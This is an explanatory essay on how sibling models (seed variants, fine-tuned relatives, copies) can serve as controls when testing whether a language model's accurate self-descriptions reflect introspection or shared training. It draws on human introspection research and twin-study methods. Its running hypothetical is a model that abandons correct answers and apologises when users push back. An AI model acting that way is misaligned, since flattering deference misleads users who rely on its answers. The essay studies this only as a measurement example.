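# Sibling models as controls for separating self-knowledge from shared training

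## Why an accurate self-description needs a control group

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about anything else. Suppose a researcher asks one how it handles disagreement, and it answers, "I tend to give in when a user pushes back." The researcher then runs several hundred conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, and in most of them the model drops the answer and apologises. The self-description is accurate, but this doesn't show that the model has any knowledge of itself, because it could have come to give the same description in quite different ways. To tell these apart, the researcher needs a control group of other models, preferably close relatives, that answer the same questions about the first model.

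### Three sources of one true sentence

The most mundane source of an accurate self-description is general text about chatbots. People have complained online that chatbots are too agreeable, and a model trained on those complaints could describe itself as too agreeable. That description would then be accurate only because the model happens to be a typical chatbot.

A developer's training may also teach a model a habit and, separately, an accurate description of that habit. For example, raters who prefer agreeable answers can push the model toward giving in to users, while example dialogues in which the assistant is candid about its weaknesses teach it to say that it gives in. The description is then correct for this particular model, but the model recalls it as a learned fact, as it would recall the capital of Peru.

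The remaining possibility is that the model reads its own states, meaning that some of the computation that makes it give in also helps produce its answer about giving in. Only this would count as privileged access, which is a way of learning facts about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks.

Explaining what "states" could mean here requires a few technical terms. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. The intermediate numbers computed on the way to an output are the activations, and they differ from one input to the next. Training starts with random weights and, in pretraining, adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, can determine the starting weights, the order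 of the text, or both, so repeating the same training process with another seed gives a somewhat different model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample conversations or answers that raters have scored. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

Giving in under pressure is a disposition, a lasting tendency stored in the weights, whereas the activations hold the model's current state during a single run. A model has no obvious way to look up its own weights, so a report on a disposition that drew on the model's own states would probably have to work by a sort of rehearsal. The question about pushback would trigger part of the computation that real pushback triggers, and the answer would reflect the result. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

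The sentence about giving in is a self-report, a model's statement about its own behaviour, dispositions or internal states. The several hundred test conversations supply the ground truth, an independent measurement of what the self-report describes. Comparing the two shows whether the self-report is accurate, but all three sources can produce an accurate self-report. A thousand more test conversations would therefore establish more firmly that the sentence is true without helping to identify which source it came from.

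Studying the wording of the report doesn't help much either, at least if people are any guide. They can give sincere, detailed reasons for choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe experiments in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and then asked participants to explain a choice they had not made. In the first experiment, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. In a later one, with 80 participants, the researchers used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning to compare 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, and found very few differences.

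### The observers of 1977

The control group comes from social psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories from their culture, rather than by remembering the process. The claim is hard to test because these theories are often right, so an accurate explanation is as consistent with it as an inaccurate one. To test it, Nisbett and Wilson put the same questions to people who had never been in the experiment.

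In one of their studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of them chosen to influence answers in a later word-association task. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. All eight such cues raised the share of target answers, on average from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, yet almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports did not match the real effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the cue had plausibly affected.

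Observers were then given only a description of the study and judged how likely each cue was to produce each target. Their judgements correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the true effects.

A companion experiment by Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, published separately the same year, used the design more fully. Women read a long application file for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who saw no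 file, answered one-line questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person. The experimenters measured the true effect of a factor as the difference in average rating between readers who had received that information and readers who had not.

| Rating | Correlation between subjects' reports and observers' predictions | Correlation between subjects' reports and true effects |
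|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The observers did about as badly as the readers on liking, sympathy and flexibility. On intelligence, their predictions correlated 0.98 with the true effects, slightly better than the readers' own reports. Psychologists had equated awareness with a correct verbal report. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test, which matters more for language models than their psychological findings do: a report counts as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than that of observers who have a general description of the situation.

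The two kinds of tie in that table mean different things, though. On liking, the readers' reports were wrong, so there is no accurate self-description to explain. The tie indicates that any access the readers had did not affect their answers, and that readers and observers shared a mistaken theory. On intelligence, the reports were right, and the tie shows that nobody needed access to be right, since everyone knows that good grades raise an estimate of intelligence. The readers may also have had access, but the observers were so close to perfect that the readers had almost no room to do better. The model that admits to giving in under pressure is most likely in the same position. If any outsider could have guessed the answer, a correct answer is almost no evidence for or against self-knowledge.

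The correlations also deserve some caution because each covers only five factors, and with five points a coefficient has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual threshold. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that in their own studies they largely chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions about the effects were no better than the subjects' reports. An early critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), objected that similarity between observers and subjects is confounded as evidence that subjects lack access. That seems right for the ties where both were highly accurate, since two people can reach the same correct answer in different ways.

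A partial replication twenty years later shows that self-reports can be highly accurate without introspection. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, gave a similar job file to 96 management students. Half were to form an overall impression of the applicant and half were to memorise as many details as possible. Reported and true effects correlated only 0.25 among the impression-formers, much as in 1977, but 0.97 among the memorisers. The higher correlation does not by itself show self-insight, because both groups gave nearly the same reports, and the impression-formers' reports correlated 0.85 with the *memorisers'* judgements. Beauvois and Cambon concluded that the memorisers had formed no impression along the way, and so fell back on common theories about applicants when the time came to judge. On this account, the same theories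 produced both their judgements and their reports. This is a close human parallel to a model whose training instilled a habit and its description together.

### People who beat their observers

*In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) reviews the first replies to the 1977 conclusion. The most telling objection is about averaging. Nisbett and Bellows had compared average reports with average effects, which treats differences between individuals as noise. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's ratings with the same reader's reports. They found small but significant correlations, so readers who called a factor influential tended to be the ones whose ratings it had moved. Peter White's own results also depended on the method of analysis, and evidence of accuracy disappeared when he analysed them across subjects, as the 1977 study had. Averaging hides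 the people whose reactions are unusual, and their self-reports are the ones that a general theory of how people react cannot supply.

Other replies used different observers. Wright and Rip had 140 high-school juniors and their parents rank 32 hypothetical colleges. Each person then described the preferences behind their own ranking and estimated those of the other two family members. The self-reports were more accurate than the relatives' estimates, even though the relatives had done the same task and had known the person for years. But Weiss and Brown found no such advantage among women who recorded their mood, and things that might affect it, every day for two months. The women's estimates of what had affected their mood differed greatly from the measured influences, and outside observers gave almost identical estimates. By the late 1980s, according to Johansson and colleagues, this line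 of research had stalled, and White called the original proposal "at present untestable".

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with models of decision-making fitted to each person's choices. Older studies had assumed that everybody adds up all the attributes in proportion to their importance, but only 40% of people did so here. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. Scored against the right model, people did well, with an average correlation of 0.80 between reported and fitted importance. A panel of 147 decision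 scientists had predicted 0.44. In a version with real films, where participants had to watch a trailer of a film they had chosen, the average correlation was 0.57.

As a control, Morris and colleagues paired each new observer with one of the original deciders, showed the observer all of that decider's choices, and paid the observer for accuracy. The deciders, who had not been paid for accuracy, were still more accurate by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. So a stranger with a full record of someone's choices recovers much of what that person can report, at least for homes, but not all of it in either version.

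The reason for the deciders' extra accuracy is less certain. Deciders might remember earlier house-hunting, or hold a private theory such as "I'm the kind of person who hates a small home", and neither of those is introspection. Observers who resembled their decider demographically did no better than other observers, and similarity explained about 1% of the variance in observers' accuracy. Experience with renting homes or choosing films made no difference to the deciders' accuracy either. Morris and colleagues think a private theory is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but concede that they cannot rule it out with their data.

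So the general claim of 1977 was too strong, at least for this kind of choice, but its control remains valid. Both camps now base their arguments on the same comparison.

### Why the observer should be a relative

An outsider can describe a subject less accurately than the subject does just because the outsider lacks the relevant background, even if introspection plays no part. Nisbett and Wilson illustrated this with a party where a loud band plays. An 18-year-old guest says the music made the party better, while a 40-year-old, predicting from personal taste, says it would make the party worse. The young guest's report is more accurate, but any other 18-year-old could have given it.

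Studies of stockbrokers had found that brokers could say, to some extent, how heavily they relied on factors such as a company's earnings. Nisbett and Wilson replied that brokers learn such rules in training and may simply be reciting them. They wanted researchers to ask brokers what they had been taught, or how some other broker weighs the same information. They suspected that a broker's description of another broker might fit the first broker's own decisions as well as the self-description did.

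Language models allow a closer control than any psychologist could arrange. An unrelated model from another company has learned from different text and different raters than the target, the model whose behaviour is in question. If it describes the target less accurately than the target describes itself, the gap may reflect only those differences. Binder and colleagues, who brought the self-versus-observer comparison to language models, dealt with this by training the outside model on records of the target's behaviour. A sibling is a different model that shares much of the target's training or weights, so it already has much of the same background. It has typically learned from the same complaints about agreeable chatbots, and it may have had the same dialogues about candour. If the sibling describes the target's behaviour under pushback as accurately as the target does, general text and shared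 training are enough to explain the target's accurate self-description. If the target does better, those two explanations become much less plausible.

How much a control shares with the target model depends on which relative is used. A seed variant is trained with the same recipe and data but has its own weights. A fine-tuned sibling starts from the same trained weights and is then trained further in a different way. A second copy runs the same weights in a separate conversation, so it lacks only the target's current activations.

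A sibling that gives in to users as often as the target does can also describe the target accurately just by describing itself, even if both models are reading their own states. A tie with a closely related sibling is therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, unless the comparison accounts for how similarly the two models behave.

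## What a comparison between self and sibling measures

Whether beating a sibling counts as introspection depends on the definition of introspection, and researchers who study language models disagree about it. Some say a model introspects only if it knows something about itself that an outsider can't find out as easily. Others define introspection only by how the model's state causes its report. By that definition, a model could introspect even if every other model knew just as much about it, so a sibling would be the wrong control.

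### Definitions with an outsider built in

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as acquiring facts about oneself that could not be derived, logically or inductively, from one's training data alone. Under its test, a model M1 introspects a fact if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. GPT-4o's correct statement that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI fails the test, because that sentence was probably in its fine-tuning data or prompt. The statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could pass, unless the training data included many corrections of the model's multiplication, from which M2 could draw the same conclusion.

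In practice, Binder and colleagues assumed that records of M1's behaviour would be about as useful to M2 as all of M1's training data. A seed variant fits the literal definition better because it was trained on the same data as M1, though it is about as capable as M1 rather than stronger.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more demanding definition. A process counts as introspection only if it informs the model about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must have no "special knowledge of the situation", but may otherwise use any method, including running the model and reading its output. Suppose a model estimates how often it gives in to users by writing ten imaginary conversations and counting the apologies. This would not qualify as introspection,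 because an outsider could have the model write the same ten conversations and count the apologies.

Beating one sibling is therefore not enough to meet this definition, because a method that uses less compute might do as well as the model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found such a method for tests in which a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from its activations. A simple linear classifier that saw only the numerical codes of the input words, before the model had processed them, matched or beat the model's predictions. This showed, without a sibling, that those tests did not require access.

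In *Introspective Interpretability*, a post from the LINGO group at MIT, Li (2026) asks for "privileged, causal self-consistency". A model, M1, must describe itself accurately, and its descriptions must change when its behaviour changes. M1 must also describe itself better than another model, M2, can when M2 has equal resources for training and answering and has access to M1's inputs and outputs. M1 may write out some reasoning first, provided that M2 could not reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone. Li proposes this standard because a model that meets it could reveal failures that an outside investigator with the same resources would miss.

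These definitions leave room for disagreement about who the outsider is. In Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the observer knows only the model's input and output texts. The number of texts the observer may collect matters a great deal. Singh and colleagues discuss models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to choose between products according to randomly drawn weights, and that could then report those weights fairly well. An observer who saw a single conversation could not have guessed the weights, but one who collected many choices could have estimated them statistically, as the experimenters did. The reports therefore show privileged access relative to the first observer but not the second, so a claim of privileged access is hard to interpret without knowing what the observer was allowed to do.

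### A definition with no outsider

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition that deliberately leaves out privileged access. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition fits the view of some philosophers and psychologists, including Nisbett and Wilson, that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. One of the paper's examples is a model that infers the setting controlling how random its output is from the oddness of a sentence it has just written.

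The natural control for this definition is to change the target's own state and check whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, calls this dependence "grounding" and makes it one of four criteria. The report must also be accurate, and the state must influence it internally, not through text the model has already produced. The model must also have registered the fact about its own state before reporting it, so an impulse to say "love" that simply comes out as the word "love" doesn't count. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criteria and tests grounding by comparing ordinary runs with runs in which the researchers altered the activations.

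The oddness-of-the-sentence example fails the requirement of internality, and Song and colleagues use an example to explain why this matters. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. This satisfies the lightweight definition, because a state of the body caused the reading and the reading caused the report. But it is not introspection in any ordinary sense, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the general point that a causal definition is plausible only if it specifies which causal processes count.

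Comparing the target with an outsider is one way to exclude thermometers, and Li treats it as a measurable test of internality. But a study can find evidence of a causal route without finding evidence of an advantage. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to report low-level signals in their own activations and examined which components produced the reports. They say their results neither support nor deny privileged access in models without such fine-tuning. To test for it, they would have to train a different model to predict the same responses.

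In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova objects that the lightweight account fails to capture introspection even when the causal link is real. She argues that introspection needs a lasting subject who has the states and reports them, whereas a language model handles each turn of a conversation as a separate event and plays a character. A novelist can write a convincing diary for a character without the character introspecting. She also argues that introspection leaves no room for a mistake about *whose* state it is. A person who feels a pain cannot wonder whether it is somebody else's, but a model's self-report may rest on public text that would support the same judgement about another system. Finally, she argues that self-monitoring is not enough for introspection, because many complex systems regulate themselves without introspecting.

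A sibling helps with only one of these arguments. If the sibling describes the target just as well from the same text, that supports the argument that the target's report rests on information that isn't specifically about itself. No accuracy score could show whether a model contains a lasting subject. This may not matter much for the more modest purpose of deciding when to trust a model's account of itself, where the useful question is whether a researcher learns more by asking the model than by asking somebody else. The comparative definitions address that question directly.

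### Four scores instead of two

The simplest comparison measures how accurately the target A describes itself and subtracts how accurately a sibling B describes A. The difference is A's self-advantage, but it also includes any difference in general ability between the two models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would behave on new questions. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the same record and predicted their behaviour better. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions. This shows that the record is useful to an outsider, but Claude Sonnet 4 may also be better at using records, which could hide a small amount of self-knowledge in the models. When the target is the more capable model, the same problem can make it appear to have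 self-knowledge that it lacks.

The remedy is to have both models describe both models. If acc(A on B) is A's accuracy in describing B, the crossed self-advantage is

[acc(A on A) − acc(B on A)] − [acc(A on B) − acc(B on B)]

Two sets of made-up scores, in per cent, show what the extra pair adds.

| Situation | A on A | B on A | A on B | B on B | Crossed self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
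| A is better at describing both models | 70 | 62 | 68 | 60 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| Each model is better at describing itself | 70 | 62 | 61 | 66 | 8 − (−5) = 13 |

In both rows, A describes itself 8 points better than B describes A, so this comparison alone would give the same evidence for self-knowledge in each. In the upper row, A also describes B 8 points better than B does, so A leads because it is the better predictor, not because it is describing itself. In the lower row, B describes itself 5 points better than A does.

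The subtraction works because it removes whatever a model brings to both targets and whatever a target brings to both models. Suppose that each score is a sum:

acc(X on Y) = average + skill of X + ease of describing Y + (bonus of X, only if X = Y)

A's skill raises both acc(A on A) and acc(A on B), and the formula subtracts one from the other, so it cancels. B's skill cancels in the same way. The ease of describing A cancels inside the first pair of brackets, and the ease of describing B cancels inside the second. Only A's bonus plus B's bonus remains, which statisticians call an interaction. *Interaction Concordance Index* (2025) applies the same split to drugs and their molecular targets, separating the general effects of the drug and the target on binding strength from what is specific to the pair.

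The result is the sum of two bonuses, so the 13 points in the example correspond to an average self-advantage of 6.5 points per model. Reporting the sum rather than the average makes the same effect look twice as large. Applied to the headline scores of Binder and colleagues for Llama 70B and GPT-4o, the formula gives 29.5 points, or just under 15 per model. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other, and found that each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

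The four scores are not enough to work out how much of the sum belongs to each model. Thirteen points could mean 6.5 for each, or 13 for A and none for B, with B's greater general skill making the scores look more even. A third sibling solves this, because three models describing one another produce six scores in which no model describes itself, enough to estimate each model's skill and how easy it is to describe. Subtracting these estimates from a model's score on itself leaves its own bonus, provided that each score is well described as a simple sum of skill, ease of description and any self-description bonus.

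The crossed self-advantage may be misleading when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose the scores are 90, 75, 75 and 50, in the same order as in the table. The crossed self-advantage is then 15 − 25, or −10 points, as though the models were worse at describing themselves. But A's odds are three times B's on both targets. They are 9 to 1 against 3 to 1 when describing A, and 3 to 1 against 1 to 1 when describing B. Measured in odds, there is no interaction, and the −10 arises because A had less room to improve on 75 than on 50. When scores are this uneven, a result that appears in percentage points but disappears in odds is weak evidence.

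The researcher also has to decide how to obtain the scores in which one model describes the other. The direct way is to tell B that the question is about A and give it some information about A. A simpler way is to collect only self-reports and compare each model's reports with both models' behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses this logic. If a model introspects, its answers about language should match its own word probabilities better than they match another model's, even when the two models are similar. If the reports fit both models equally well, they are not specific to the model that made them. If they fit the model that made them better, the result is harder to interpret, because B was never asked to describe A and might have done well if it had been.

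Scoring can also introduce bias. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their own repeated forecasts would disagree. A model then read the finished forecasts and listed the actual points of disagreement. If the same model writes both lists, they may match because of its habits of phrasing and selection, even without self-knowledge. The study therefore separately varied which model made the forecasts, which predicted the disagreements and which extracted them. Models predicted the disagreements in their own forecasts at most marginally better than those in another model's. Changing only the model that extracted the disagreements moved the study's main measure by about 11 points, so a model that has no part in the self-report can greatly affect its score.

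### What a positive result leaves open

A clearly positive crossed score means that at least one of the models has something that helps it describe itself and that its sibling lacks or cannot use as well. That something could just be information. If A's training data included a published evaluation of A, and B's included one of B, each would describe itself better by reciting what it had read. Crossing the design does not remove this advantage, because each model has it only when describing itself. A similar worry applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by outside models, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the models had a written reasoning trace that the outside models did not see. However, the Gemma 3 models showed the same advantage without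 producing a trace, so the trace cannot be the whole explanation.

Even when both models have the same information, there are several ways a model could predict its own behavior better than the other model can. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models may simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of the reply it would give to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally compute its likely continuation, "Fuji", and then pick out the "u". This would use the machinery that normally produces its answers, which another model does not have.

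Singh and colleagues count this as privileged access but not yet as introspection in the strong sense. They think strong introspection requires the report to come from a second-order representation, one that is about another state of the model. In self-simulation, the model only has to compute an ordinary answer a little early and then extract a property of that answer. They compare this with sentiment analysis. A model that labels a film review as negative also reads the label off its activations, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. More accurate reports would not show which kind of process produced them, since both can produce identical reports. Researchers would need a test on which the two processes lead to different answers, and eventually evidence from inside the model.

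A model may also have an advantage in explaining its own activations because of how models are built. An outside model must first learn to translate those activations into its own internal code, while the target doesn't have to. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture and see no sign of a special introspective process. Li describes the same asymmetry but counts it in favour of self-explanation, because a model that needs no translation should need less training. They disagree about whether this advantage counts as introspection. A fine-tuned sibling starts from the target's own weights, so it should have much less to translate than an unrelated model. This makes it harder to attribute the target's advantage over such a sibling to translation.

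Success with one kind of fact also doesn't imply success with others. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical model trained to count the places where researchers have secretly duplicated its internal state. The model would probably become good at this, but there is no clear reason to expect it to get better at reporting anything else.

### Why two hungry twins look like two guessers

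A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one when the control is a close relative. Aoki and colleagues illustrate privileged access with hunger, which people know they feel without watching themselves, while others have to infer it from signs. Suppose twins have both missed lunch and are hungry. Asked about themselves, each says "hungry" from direct knowledge. Asked about the other, each also says "hungry", perhaps only because they feel hungry themselves. All four answers are correct, so the crossed self-advantage is zero. Twins who felt nothing, but had both learned that people get hungry when they miss lunch, would give the same four answers.

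Siblings that behave almost identically are close to this position, so comparing them can understate how much access they have to their own states. Suppose that two models answer yes-or-no questions about themselves by reading their own states and are right 80% of the time. When asked about the other, each gives the answer it would give about itself. An answer that is right for one sibling is also right for the other where they behave alike, but wrong where they differ. If they differ on 10% of the questions, each is right about its sibling 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74%, of the time, and the crossed self-advantage is 12 points. If they differ on only 2% of the questions, it falls to 2.4 points, although the models' access is unchanged. In general it is 2*d*(2*a* − 1), where *d* is the share of questions on which the siblings differ and *a* is their accuracy about themselves, assuming that *a*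 is the same on the questions where they differ as on those where they agree.

The rival definitions classify such a pair differently. For Comșa and Shanahan, both models introspect, since each state causes an accurate report. Under the test of Binder and colleagues, the fact does not count as introspective, however the two models arrived at it, because a model with the same training data has also reported it. Song and colleagues exclude third parties with special knowledge of the situation, and a sibling in the same state as the target arguably has some. Li places explainers that share the target's architecture or starting weights partway between outside observers and the model itself, because their success may already draw on some privileged access. On either of these last two accounts, a tie with a close sibling is weak evidence about whether the target has privileged access.

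Researchers can separate self-knowledge from shared training by asking sibling models about behaviour on which they already differ, or by changing a state in one and leaving the other alone. Suppose twins have both missed lunch, and one is then given a sandwich. If both can feel their own hunger, their reports about themselves will now differ, and the twin who has eaten will be wrong to assume that the other feels the same. If they are only applying what they have learned about missed lunches, and neither knows about the sandwich, both will still say they are hungry.

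## What twin studies show about using relatives as controls

Researchers who study human twins can seldom change one twin and leave the other alone, as in the sandwich example. They can't assign genes, childhoods or years of schooling, so they infer the effects of these from how similar twins are and which of their differences are correlated. Geneticists, epidemiologists and economists have argued about these methods for decades, and most of the mistakes they have found could also occur in studies of related language models.

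### How much of a likeness comes from genes

The classical twin design compares identical twins with fraternal twins. Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and start life with the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variation that makes people differ. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, the extra likeness suggests that genes influence that trait.

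To put numbers on this, geneticists divide the variation in a trait into three parts. The heritable part, *A*, comes from genetic differences. The shared environment, *C*, covers everything else that makes twins who grow up together alike, such as their parents' income. The unshared part, *E*, is whatever makes even identical twins differ, such as an illness that only one of them had. Identical twins have all of *A* and *C* in common, while fraternal twins have half of *A* and all of *C*. Their correlations on the trait should therefore be

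r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

The three parts add up to 1, so two correlations are enough to find all of them. The solutions are known as Falconer's formulas, after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

E = 1 − r(identical)

Suppose that test scores correlate 0.80 between identical twins and 0.50 between fraternal twins. The heritable part is then 2 × 0.30, or 0.60. The unshared part is 1.00 − 0.80, or 0.20, and the shared environment is also 0.20. These are shares of the differences between people, so they don't mean that 60% of any one person's score comes from genes. The model also treats the effects of genes as simply adding up. *How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, notes that parents' genes also affect children indirectly, through the home that the parents create, and that this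 counts as shared environment if both kinds of twins experience it similarly.

For language models, the nearest equivalent of genes is the starting weights, and that of the home is the training data. A researcher could use the same reasoning to ask why two sibling models describe themselves alike. But explaining why the descriptions are alike doesn't show whether either is accurate, let alone whether a model produced it by reading its own states. A different twin design comes closer to testing that.

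### Comparing twins who differ

The co-twin control design compares twins who differ in one exposure (a possible cause) to see whether they also differ in the outcome. *Education differences in sickness absence and the role of health behaviors* applies it to the finding that people with less education take more sick leave. Education might protect health, or the same genes and upbringing might lead to both longer schooling and better health. Identical twins share their genes and upbringing, so if the twin with less education still tends to take more sick leave, those can't be the whole explanation. If the association disappears within pairs, genes or upbringing probably produced it.

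The logic is easiest to see in a simple equation for each twin's outcome:

outcome = family background + *b* × exposure + everything else

Subtracting one twin's equation from the other's removes the family background, even if nobody has measured it:

difference in outcome = *b* × difference in exposure + difference in everything else

Ordinary siblings can also serve as controls. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, give the example of a mother who took the painkiller acetaminophen for many days in one pregnancy but not in another. If the drug raises the risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the exposed child should have a higher risk than the unexposed one. If the drug and ADHD are associated only because mothers with ADHD traits take more painkillers and also pass on the relevant genes, the two children should have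 the same risk on average.

In a comparison of language models, the exposure could be how often a model gives in to users, and the outcome could be how often it says it gives in. Across models from many developers, the two may be correlated because some developers taught their models both the habit and the description. If two models are siblings and the one that gives in more also reports giving in more, the training they share can't explain the difference. Each model only has to describe itself, so this test complements the crossed comparison, in which models also describe each other.

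### When the likeness or the difference misleads

Falconer's formulas assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in the respects that affect the trait. Fosse, Joseph and Richardson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, question this equal-environments assumption for schizophrenia, whose heritability twin studies estimate at about 80%. They argue that the assumption probably fails if bullying, abuse and other childhood adversities are more alike in identical pairs. The formulas would then count the extra similarity as genetic. The correlations of 0.80 and 0.50 in the example above would also arise if genes accounted for 0.40 of the variance, shared environment for 0.40 and unshared environment for 0.20, and fraternal twins had only three quarters of that shared environment in common. The formulas would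 still give a heritability of 0.60.

A researcher who compares a close sibling with a distant one can make the same mistake. Suppose a model from the target's developer, built from the same starting weights as the target, describes the target better than another company's model does. The shared weights may be the reason, but the developer may also have trained both of its models with the same raters, example dialogues and documents about its products. The researcher has to match this later training before attributing the extra accuracy to the weights.

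Twins can also affect each other. Kristensen, Pipper and Hjelmborg (2025), in *Causal interpretation of the sibling comparison*, call this interference and explain that comparing an exposed twin with an unexposed one gives the effect of a person's own exposure minus the effect of having an exposed twin. If a therapy lowers a child's symptom score by 10 points, and having a treated twin lowers it by 4, the comparison within pairs gives a reduction of 6 points.

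Language models affect each other mostly through text. One sibling's published conversations can end up in the other's training data, and in a distillation pair, one model learned from the other's outputs. Suppose the target gives in to users and says so, and a sibling that gives in less often learns the same self-description from the target's transcripts. Their reports will then differ less than their behaviour does, so the comparison will make the reports look less responsive to behaviour than they are. Running the test in separate conversations prevents influence during the test, but not during training.

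Twin results also depend on the population studied. If every family in the example provided the same home, the shared-environment part would fall to zero and heritability would rise from 0.60 to 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, although nobody's genes had changed. Similarly, if a researcher trains ten models on one dataset and varies only the seed, the seed will account for all the differences between them. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* also points out that twins may differ from other siblings in important ways, and that sibling studies exclude people without siblings. Likewise, a result from siblings that share one small model's training recipe might not hold for a larger model or another recipe.

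Most pairs in a twin study may contribute nothing to its estimate. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the usual analysis estimates the effect only for pairs in which one member had the exposure and the other did not. If 5% of 2,000 twin pairs differ in exposure, the entire estimate comes from 100 pairs, and those families may be unusual. Sibling models that give in to users on the same questions are like twins with the same exposure, so the comparison depends on the number of disagreement items, the questions on which the two models behave differently. These may be unusual too. Many could be questions that both models answer inconsistently, so that the difference between them is mostly chance.

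### Why did one twin stay at school longer?

Economists have used identical twins to estimate how much a year of schooling adds to wages. They compared the wages of twins who had spent different numbers of years at school, assuming the twins were equally able. But equally able twins with the same genes and upbringing might be expected to choose the same amount of schooling, so something else must have made them differ. If one stayed longer because of greater ability, the wage gap partly reflects ability.

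Sandewall, Cesarini and Johannesson (2014), in *The co-twin methodology and returns to schooling*, tested the assumption that differences in schooling between identical twins are unrelated to ability. They used Swedish men's IQ scores from military enlistment at about 18. Within identical pairs, the twin with the higher score tended to get more schooling, and also to earn more than the extra schooling could explain. Controlling for IQ reduced the estimated return to schooling by about 15%. An IQ test measures only part of the ability that affects wages, so the full bias could be larger.

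*Sibling comparison designs* (Frisell, Öberg and colleagues, 2012) showed with algebra and simulations that within-pair estimates are free of confounding by anything siblings share, but are more biased than ordinary estimates by confounders they don't share. The within-pair estimate is always more biased than the ordinary one if siblings are less alike in the confounder than in the exposure. Subtracting one sibling's values from the other's removes most of the useful variation in an exposure they largely share, so whatever still differs between them has more influence on the result.

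A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose that ability affects both schooling and wages, and that a twin's schooling depends on the co-twin's ability only because the twins' abilities are alike. Then

bias within pairs / bias among unrelated people = (1 − r(ability)) / (1 − r(schooling))

where each *r* is the correlation between twins. If schooling correlates 0.8 and ability 0.9, comparing twins halves the bias. If ability correlates only 0.5, it makes the bias 2.5 times as large. If the two correlations are equal, the twins might as well be strangers as far as this bias is concerned, a point that Sandewall and colleagues trace to the economist Zvi Griliches in 1979.

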